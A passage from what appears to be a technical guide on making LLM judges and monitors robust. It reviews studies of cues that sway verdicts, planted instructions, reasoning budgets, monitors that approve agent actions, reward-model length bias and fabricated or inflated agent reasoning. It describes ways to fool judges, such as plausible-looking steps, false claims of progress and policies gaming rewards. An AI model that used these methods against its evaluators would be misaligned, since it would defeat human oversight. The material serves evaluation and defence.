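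Subramanian estimates that a thousand JudgeBench verdicts from GPT-5.6 cost $3.29 at list prices with thinking off and $6.76 with it on. This roughly twofold increase is close to the 1.8-fold increase in computation for Qwen3-4B. Delay can be a bigger problem than price. On a laptop, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge with thinking on took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

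When many responses answer the same question, a reasoning model can solve it once and a cheaper judge can check each response against that solution. Subramanian tested this on 180 questions, each with a single correct answer and sixteen responses. GPT-5.6 ranked a correct response first 74.4% of the time with thinking off and 91.2% with it on. The decision model Jev, given one reference answer from GPT-5.6, did so 90.8% of the time at about a sixteenth of the cost of the thinking judge. The method fails when a question has no single correct answer. On questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

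Another option is to send only uncertain cases to a reasoning judge. On LLMBar, a test of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions, the decision model pplx-decider passed 17% of items to Opus and matched the accuracy of using Opus for everything (91.7%). This saves money, but it doesn't help when a cue makes the first judge confidently wrong.

### Checks to run in both modes

1. Use the same model and prompts, and switch only the thinking. Record clean accuracy separately for questions with a checkable answer and questions of preference.
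2. Repeat every prompt in each mode, so that each mode has its own consistency rate.
3. Swap the order of the answers.
4. Add a false majority claim, a fake citation and an expert endorsement, one at a time. Put each on the worse answer and then on the better one.
5. Add an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If it changes as many verdicts as the majority claim does, the judge is unsteady, and the majority has no special pull.
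6. Compare the excess (CR − RR) between modes.

The sample should be larger than in most of these studies. If a cue changes 30% of verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points with 150 pairs and about ±4 points with 600.

### What a failure looks like in the reasoning

Wang and colleagues published condensed reasoning from R1 and R1-70b that shows a claim about majority opinion influencing a verdict. Two answers state the same fact, that a character called Corelli has a passion for music and romance, and the prompt adds that 90% of people think answer A is better. Before considering the 90% figure, the reasoning notes that the facts are the same and proposes to compare completeness. It then takes the figure as a sign of having missed something. On a second look, it describes A as giving context and evidence and B as stating facts without support, and it chooses A as the more comprehensive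 answer.

This is rationalisation toward a cue, in which the cue moves the verdict and the judge then produces reasons about quality that fit. Someone who read only the last lines would see an ordinary judgement about completeness. In another example, R1 finds evidence against an option in a history question, notes that a professor endorses it, and chooses it anyway while admitting doubt. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either pattern occurs.

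Both examples mention the cue, but *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found judges that never did. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels giving the date of writing had a larger effect, with the first answer chosen 72% of the time when marked as new and 42% when marked as old. In every condition, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any written justification. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

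The prompt in that study asked for the choice first and a brief reason afterwards, so these were explanations after the fact. Reasoning written before the verdict may reveal more, as R1's did. But searching it for words like "expert" or "90%" will miss cases where the cue influenced the verdict without being mentioned.

Labels can also affect a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. It varied only the labels saying what kind of system had written each summary. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The share was 10% or less for the other three models.

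Asking for more structured reasoning didn't stop a confident tone from swaying the judge. When Tapwal and colleagues gave one summary a more confident tone, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 8 to 14 points under a prompt that named four grading criteria, compared with 4 to 11 under a plain prompt. They suggest that a confident tone can earn credit under criteria such as fluency. However, the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so this isn't a clean test of letting the judge reason first. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

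It is therefore most useful to compare the judge's reasoning on the same pair with and without the cue. Warning signs include a criterion that appears only with the cue, or a passage that the judge calls concise in one version and unsupported in the other. The sample should include pairs where the verdict stayed the same as well as pairs where it changed.

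## How long to let the judge reason

Once thinking is on, whoever runs the judge has to choose a reasoning budget, which limits how much the judge writes before its verdict. The budget may be a number of tokens or an effort level such as low, medium or high. Neither sets the exact length, because a model with a larger budget tends to write more but doesn't always use it all. Researchers who need tighter control use budget forcing, in which a program cuts off the reasoning at the limit and makes the model answer. If the model stops reasoning early, the program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue.

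Longer reasoning made models much harder to manipulate in some tests, but in others it led to overthinking, in which accuracy falls because the model reasons for too long. Most of these studies test models that answer questions or carry out tasks, and only a few test judges.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

The claim that longer reasoning protects a model comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025). OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems alongside a passage that the prompt told them to ignore. An attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42, whatever the question. Longer passages and more attempts made the attacks more successful. But for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as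 the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five effort levels, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed (15.6 to 16.8). When the researchers replayed the successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

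Longer reasoning helped reliably only where the rule was clear. On requests for possibly harmful information, attackers could usually find a wording that the policy did not plainly forbid, and longer reasoning did little to stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to a court, where more time helps a judge apply the law but does not make a vague law clearer. The same applies to AI judges, because a criterion such as "the answer should be helpful" leaves room for argument however long the judge reasons, unlike a clear one such as "the final number must match the reference."

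The study also found an important exception. Reasoning length varies even at a single effort setting, and at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in those of median length. In these longest cases, the model seemed stuck in unproductive loops. The length may not have caused the failures, since a confusing input could produce both long reasoning and a wrong answer, but unusually long reasoning is still a useful warning sign. Unusually short reasoning is too, because one attack worked by making o1-mini reason less.

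*CAVEAT* (September 2026) found a similar benefit in a newer model that makes purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attempts to steer it in 51.7% of purchases at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high, while GPT-5.5's resistance rate levelled off.

These studies test agents and assistants, not judges. An assistant can resist planted text by ignoring it and continuing with the user's task, but a judge has to read that text closely because it is what the judge is grading.

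### Longer reasoning and lost accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues found the opposite in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025). They built tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the prompt says something like "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two.

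Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In its reasoning, the model got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distracting details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways, which helps show whether longer reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them. In one set-up, they requested different reasoning budgets. In the other, they left the length to the model, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. Requesting a larger budget did not produce the same fall, so R1's long responses may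 have been a sign that it had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused the decline.

In another of their tasks, which is closer to judging, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, including hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. As its reasoning budget grew, they followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this. A judge scoring an essay also has to weigh several features, and long reasoning could lead it from the one that matters to others that only sound relevant.

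The researchers designed these tasks to expose overthinking, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Results also varied by model. For example, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the fruit questions when the researchers set its effort level.

### Overthinking in judges

The most direct evidence on judges comes from *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether another model's solution was correct. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the solution. Thirteen of the judges worked under token budgets of both 10 and 8,192, and each made 64,824 judgements per budget.

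The table shows accuracy for six of them. GSM-Plus contains variations on school mathematics problems, and WinoGrande tests the ability to identify which of two things an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, 10 → 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande, 10 → 8,192 tokens | All eight datasets, 10 → 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% → 67.5% | 48.6% → 70.5% | 43.2% → 65.5% |
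| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% → 85.5% | 58.5% → 65.7% | 77.7% → 76.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% → 91.6% | 71.4% → 94.6% | 87.6% → 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% → 89.7% | 91.6% → 75.5% | 86.8% → 83.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0% → 90.3% | 93.9% → 92.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% → 91.6% | 93.2% → 94.7% | 89.5% → 87.9% |

Qwen3-4B gained 23 points on WinoGrande and lost 6 on GSM-Plus, so its overall accuracy barely changed. The overall figure therefore hides the effect of the reasoning budget on each benchmark.

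Laddha and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the subject. Short verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and long reasoning did better on general questions for 8 of the 13. Both majorities are narrow, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points on WinoGrande. A judge's starting accuracy predicts the GSM-Plus results better. All five judges that scored below 90% with 10 tokens improved with the larger budget. Seven of the eight that scored above 90% got worse, but they also had less room to improve than to decline.

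Laddha and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. Given room to reason, the judge followed the plausible steps and reached the wrong verdict. A writer could exploit this by making the steps look convincing to get a wrong answer accepted. The researchers do not report how many of the errors fit this description.

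The prompt changed along with the budget, however. The 10-token prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is nearly all the task requires when a reference answer is available. Some of the loss may therefore come from what the judge looked at rather than how long it reasoned. The scoring also favours short verdicts because it counts a solution as correct whenever the final answer is right, so a reasoning judge would lose a point for rejecting a right answer reached through faulty steps. Two budgets are also too few to show where accuracy starts to fall.

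Long reasoning may be more useful for scoring quality. On 80 conversations, the scores of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models, compared with 0.22 for Phi-4. But on summaries scored by human experts, Phi-4 did slightly better (0.52 versus 0.48), so the reasoning version may only have learned to score more like a large model.

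### Longer reasoning and pressure on the judge

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether the budget affects how easily instructions sway a judge. They tried six instructions in the prompt, such as telling the judge to be strict or lenient, and measured the gap between its best and worst accuracy, where a smaller gap means the instructions swayed it less.

| Judge | Gap with 10 tokens (points) | Gap with 8,192 tokens (points) |
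|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.49 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 | 11.74 |

Longer reasoning made two judges steadier and three less steady, though the changes for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 were small. When told to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 points with the short reasoning budget, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. With the long budget, it lost only about 2. Phi-4-mini, by contrast, lost 12 points with the long budget when told to be strict, because its reasoning led it to reject correct solutions.

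These results are more informative about prompt wording than about attacks. The instructions were in the part of the prompt that the judge's operator controls, so the person whose work is under review could not normally add them. But the results show that wording that is harmless with short verdicts can distort long ones, so an operator who raises the budget should test the prompt again.

### When the monitor lacks information

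*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. Each plan came in a correct version and a version with one wrong action at the end. The monitor reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions at once.

Han and colleagues scored each monitor by its recall minus its false alarm rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that rejects everything scores 0. When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed two retail actions at a time, its recall was 80% and its false alarm rate 19%, for a score of 0.60. With eight actions, recall rose to 97% and the false alarm rate to 94%, so the score fell to 0.04. All six monitors in the main test did best with one or two actions.

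The researchers then ran another model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off.

| Actions reviewed at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Retail, thinking off | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Apps, thinking on | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Apps, thinking off | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On the retail tasks, the monitor's performance dropped by about 0.25 between two-action and eight-action plans without thinking, and by about 0.69 with it. The drop was larger because thinking helped a great deal on short plans and made no difference on the longest ones, so it isn't evidence that thinking did harm. On tasks that involved several apps, thinking had no clear effect on the size of the drop. The retail figures come from about 30 correct plans, so small differences between them mean little.

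More effort did not help GPT-5.6 Sol with long plans either. Han and colleagues asked it how likely each plan was to contain an error, then calculated how often it gave a wrong plan a higher likelihood than a correct one. For plans with eight actions, it did so 66% of the time at the highest effort and 65% at the lowest. Guessing would give 50%. The two runs were 13 days apart, so the model may have changed in between.

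Much of the problem was missing information. The agent had not yet carried out the actions, so the monitor could not see what the earlier ones would return, such as order details. Supplying those results cut Llama's false alarm rate on eight retail actions from 94% to 29% and raised its score from 0.04 to 0.49. Reasoning can't supply a missing order record or establish whether a cited book exists. Having the monitor review one or two actions at a time is better than giving it a larger reasoning budget for eight.

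Worked examples, which had corrected the grade predictions, were less clearly useful here. Four examples cut Llama's false alarm rate on eight actions from 92% to 39%, but also cut its recall from 97% to 79%. The two examples of acceptance alone reduced false alarms at least as much, and even the two examples of rejection made the monitor reject less often. Han and colleagues conclude that the examples made the monitor more lenient but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

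### Two proposed conditions

Researchers have proposed two conditions for when longer reasoning improves robustness. Neither has good evidence from judges yet.

One is that the attacker can't see the reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to vary the reasoning of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they scored only the final output, they largely confirmed OpenAI's result. With more reasoning, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, helped by a prompt that told it to ignore them. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

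When they checked the reasoning itself for unwanted content, the trend reversed. On the same kind of test, the score of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew. The explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a probability p of containing something unwanted, the chance that a text of L tokens contains it somewhere is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

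If p were 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if p isn't fixed, extending a text can never lower the chance that it contains such a token, so the decline is partly built into the measure.

This measure doesn't suit most judges, because someone who wants a bad answer accepted cares about the verdict, and a judge that mentions a planted instruction while reasoning may still reject the answer. Wu and colleagues make the same point about planted instructions in general. Exposed reasoning is a more serious problem when the judge's prompt contains a secret, such as the reference answer, because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal it. Exposed reasoning could also show a writer which features the judge rewards. The safest course is to return only the verdict to whoever wrote the answer and keep the reasoning for audits.

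Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect a judge that can use tools while it reasons, because a tool call takes effect whether or not anyone reads the text around it. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, one model avoided unsafe tool calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. A judge that looks up citations should therefore have read-only tools.

The other proposed condition is that the model is already fairly robust. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH): extra computation adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can't apply its instructions to an input it doesn't understand, however long it reasons.

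They tested this on models that read images. An attacker altered a picture's pixels to force a particular reply, and the researchers measured how strongly each model resisted giving it. Telling the model to disregard text in the picture raised resistance from 12.4 to 21.1 in the most robust of three models but barely changed it in the middle one (7.0 to 7.2), and the attack succeeded completely on the least robust. This experiment varied the instruction rather than the amount of reasoning. More direct support comes from a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, which gained little robustness from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part to withstand attacks.

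If RICH applies to judges, training a judge on examples of manipulation should make a larger reasoning budget more useful. The results with strict and lenient instructions do not fit this prediction neatly. Llama-3.1-8B was the least steady of the five judges with the short budget and gained the most from the long one, while Phi-4-mini was steady with the short budget and lost the most with the long one. But changing the wording of a prompt is very different from altering pixels, and five judges are too few to settle the question.

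### Choosing a budget

The best reasoning budget depends on the model, the task and the manipulation, so the practical answer is to run a sweep, which means trying several budgets and measuring the results.

1. Pick four or five budgets, from thinking off to the largest affordable one. Keep the rest of the prompt identical.
2. Prepare clean items with known answers, and a manipulated version of each. Include wrong answers with plausible steps, and irrelevant material that invites analysis.
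3. Run both versions at every budget, and repeat the clean items to measure consistency.
4. Record the number of tokens the judge actually used. Two settings that produce the same length are not really two budgets.
5. Report false acceptances and false alarms separately, so that a judge which rejects more of everything doesn't look more careful.
6. Plot clean accuracy and accuracy under manipulation against the average length, with a separate plot for each kind of task.
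7. Look for the point where the curves part, meaning that accuracy under manipulation falls or stalls while clean accuracy holds steady or keeps rising. Choose a budget just before it.
8. Confirm the choice on items that were not part of the sweep, because the best of five noisy results will look better than it is.

The figures below are invented, for a judge tested on 600 clean items and their manipulated versions.

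| Average reasoning length | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under manipulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| 900 tokens | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| 3,500 tokens | 91% | 84% | 7 points |
| 12,000 tokens | 92% | 79% | 13 points |

With a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens, the judge gets 6 more clean items right than with 3,500, a difference that could easily be chance, but 30 more manipulated items wrong. Someone who tested only clean items would therefore choose the longer budget. The shorter one is more accurate if more than a sixth of real answers are manipulated, and it costs less regardless.

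If both curves are still rising at the largest budget, the choice depends on cost and delay. If accuracy under manipulation stays flat as the budget grows, the judge probably lacks information, such as whether a citation is real, and the operator should supply the missing facts or remove the cue.

The sweep should also record the judge's confidence, which can grow during reasoning even when the verdict is wrong. A judge that provides rewards needs a separate test during training, because the policy will adapt to whatever reasoning budget the judge has.

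After choosing a budget, the operator should keep logging reasoning length and compare accuracy in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning to accuracy in typical cases. If accuracy is clearly lower in the longest cases, a person or a different judge can review them. Letting the same judge reason for longer would repeat the condition in which it was failing.

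## What the judge reads: long answers and displayed reasoning

An AI judge has to see the answer, but its operator can choose whether to also show it any reasoning the answerer wrote out. The judge can favour an answer for its length as well as its content. Extra text may give the judge more evidence, but it also gives the answerer more ways to influence the verdict.

### Testing for verbosity bias

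Long answers are often better because they are more complete, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. To isolate the bias, a tester has to add length without adding content. *Judging the Judges* does this with 50 padding pairs, in which one answer elaborates on the other without adding facts, and the right verdict is a tie. It also uses 25 truncation pairs, in which one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so the judge should choose the longer one.

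The bias score comes from the padding pairs:

b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

A judge with no length preference scores 0, and one that always picks the longer answer scores +1.

| Judge | b, plain prompt | b, told to reason step by step | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
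| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude ignored padding. The truncation pairs are most informative about GPT-4o and Claude, which still recognised the complete answer. High scores on these pairs don't rule out a bias towards length in Llama or the Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right.

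The sample is only 50 pairs, and Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity. In 16 of the pairs, the rewrite was also shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one.

Telling the judge to reason step by step raised the score for four of the five judges, but only GPT-4o's change was large. The same instruction reduced another bias, a preference for answers with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. On the same kind of scale, this preference fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Reasoning can therefore make a judge less sensitive to one surface feature and more sensitive to another.

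Padding pairs are also a demanding test, because the answers are equally good and even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. In Subramanian's test, where one answer was better, lengthening the worse one rarely changed GPT-5.6's verdict. A tester should use both kinds of pair, since a policy in training will often produce several answers of similar quality.

### Length bias in reward models

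Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length can outweigh correctness. They gave five reward models three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank each of the two correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

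None of the five did. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at preferring an ordinary correct answer to a wrong one, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and ranked a wrong answer above a correct one more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

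Fein and colleagues then corrected the bias inside the model. A reward model converts a text into a vector of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged h over the wordy correct answers and over the ordinary ones, took the difference, and scaled it to a unit vector p, which points in the direction of wordiness. They then removed that component before the model computed its score:

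h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction removes the influence of wordiness, so it narrowed the gap whether the model had rewarded or penalised wordy answers. On a general benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended chat, the researchers built new vectors from chat data instead of reusing those from mathematics, so an operator may need a separate correction for each kind of task.

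### When correcting length moves the problem

A judge that supplies rewards presents a harder problem, because the policy can respond to the correction. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

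They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

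The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, though, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have concluded that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature that the reward model also favours.

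A standard result about this kind of training helps explain why. If training runs to its ideal end point, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Subtracting the length penalty multiplies the weight of an n-token response by exp(−λn / 100β). That factor depends only on the number of tokens, so a warning that the answer may be wrong costs as much as a repeated sentence of the same length.

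Reward models already give lower scores to answers with such warnings. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of doubt. A length penalty therefore further rewards the policy for leaving out doubt. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that this is probably how the penalty makes answers more confident, but they did not test it separately. This effect also doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, which could partly come from having less room to work out an answer.

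The experiment used one small policy and one reward model. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already penalised wordy correct answers, so a length penalty might do less harm on a model that favoured length.

A more general proof shows that no score from a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish successful correction from substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test set. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, one picks up a new bias without improving, and one just gets worse. The test score is the same in all four cases because it contains no information about the responses each policy later produces.

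A published length correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many prompts. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newer reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model before trusting the correction, either in a short training run or by using the model to pick the best of many sampled answers. The tester should then compare correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) with and without the correction, for at least two starting policies. Even this test covers only the features the tester chooses to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and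 found that none came with enough information to rule out substitution.

### Text that only looks like reasoning

Text that looks like reasoning but contains no argument can sway a judge. In their study of majority claims and expert endorsements, Wang and colleagues also inserted a phrase suggesting a pause for thought between the two answers being compared. The phrase moved DeepSeek-R1's verdicts towards the second answer. The researchers suggest that this is because text after such a phrase is usually the conclusion in the model's training data. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar tendency, which again suggests that the cause is something the DeepSeek models share rather than reasoning itself.

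Several of the same researchers then built THEATER, a benchmark presented in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It tests 17 models as judges of answer pairs, with added text that doesn't change which answer is right. The added text is either a short cue that only suggests deliberation or fabricated reasoning that argues for the wrong answer.

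Short cues lowered accuracy by 10% to 15% on the most vulnerable preference questions and typically by 2% to 9% on factual ones. OpenAI's o1 fell from 79% to 65% accuracy on preference questions. However, the wrong answer always came second in these tests, so a cue that simply pushes verdicts towards the later answer would lower accuracy. The same cue might raise accuracy if the right answer came second.

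Reasoning models resisted fabricated reasoning better than ordinary models did on factual questions, where they can check a claim, but worse on matters of preference. A brief statement supporting the wrong answer misled the models more than a longer argument did. But the published example of such a statement is a claim that most experts agree, which is closer to a false endorsement than to fake reasoning.

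The benchmark's main conclusion is that reasoning models are generally less robust, because ordinary models kept about 10% more of their verdicts when short cues were added. The researchers report no repeats of the unaltered prompts, so the figure isn't corrected for verdicts that would have changed by chance, which weakens this evidence. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had about the same accuracy as an ordinary Qwen model of the same size but kept nearly 15 points fewer of its verdicts. Random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right could produce that pattern.

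The published reasoning texts provide more direct evidence of a weakness specific to reasoning. In a few examples, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B repeated the fabricated argument almost word for word as part of their own analysis, a step that ordinary judges don't have because they answer at once.

Robustness rose steadily with size in the ordinary Qwen models, but the DeepSeek-R1 models gained little between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Warning the judge about misleading reasoning raised accuracy on chemistry questions by 6% to 10% when the addition was a short cue. The warning mostly failed on preference questions, and telling reasoning models to reflect on their own bias sometimes lowered their accuracy by as much as 8%.

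### Showing the judge the answerer's reasoning

Real reasoning might be more useful to a judge, since a mistake in the steps can expose a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on 500 questions from each of several datasets, showing them first only the answer and then the answerer's reasoning as well. The paper's tables label the second condition "with Think", which refers to the reasoning the judges read. The judges themselves gave their verdicts without reasoning.

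Qwen3-32B answered general-knowledge questions, and only 35.6% of its answers were correct. The smaller Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, accepted 63.8% of the answers when it was shown only the answer and 93.6% when it was also shown the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

The next table shows false acceptance rates, calculated from the published results, for two answerers.

| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers: answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: answer only | With reasoning |
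|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 91% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48% | 39% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 63% |

The stronger judges handled Qwen3-32B's reasoning much better than Qwen3-8B did. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all of them, including Claude, whose false acceptance rate rose fivefold. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong. A judge that handles one model's reasoning well may fail on another's, so an operator should repeat the test whenever the model being judged changes.

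Strong judges sometimes seemed to benefit from seeing the reasoning. On answers from the weaker Qwen3-8B, it raised Claude's agreement with the truth from 75.8% to 84.0%. Claude accepted 8% of wrong answers, down from 29%, but it also accepted only 56% of correct ones, down from 91%. Its overall agreement rose because 77% of the answers were wrong. If these rates held for other mixes of answers, showing Claude the reasoning would improve its agreement only when fewer than about 38% of answers were correct.

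The opposite distortion appears on easy mathematics, where seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct, and it accepted 99% of them. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. Agreement alone can't show whether reasoning helps a judge tell good answers from bad ones or only makes it more lenient.

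Tu and colleagues also tested what the judges were responding to by putting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%, although the answers were the same. Putting the sentences at the end had a smaller effect. Replacing them with false statements usually lowered acceptance further, but increasing the number of false statements did not consistently lower it more. The judges were responding to both how well the reasoning flowed and whether it was true.

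### When an agent describes its own progress

Records of an agent's work usually include its reasoning, which a judge may use to understand the purpose of its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes tests on 800 records of agents using websites. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged, judges accepted more failed runs as successes. Changes of style usually raised false acceptance rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, and false claims of progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and one other judge.

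Giving the judge more computation helped, especially against changes in style. The figures below appear to be relative increases in false acceptances, not percentage points.

| Extra computation | Increase from changed style | Increase from invented progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking budget raised from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | 23% → 12% | 36% → 22% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 4 verdicts raised to 32 | 23% → 15% | 93% → 84% |

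Claude was already more resistant to changes of style with a budget of 4,000 tokens, but this gain shrank at budgets above 8,000. This fits the earlier evidence that the largest budget is not always the safest. Majority voting did little to protect against false claims of progress, presumably because most votes relied on the same false claim.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge removes this weakness entirely, but it lowered recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. Recall fell by about 13 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning reduced false acceptances but also lowered recall. These measures seem to have made most judges stricter but no better at distinguishing real progress from invented progress. Accuracy on unaltered records was again a poor predictor of how much the rewritten reasoning would sway a judge, since judges with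 similar accuracy differed widely.

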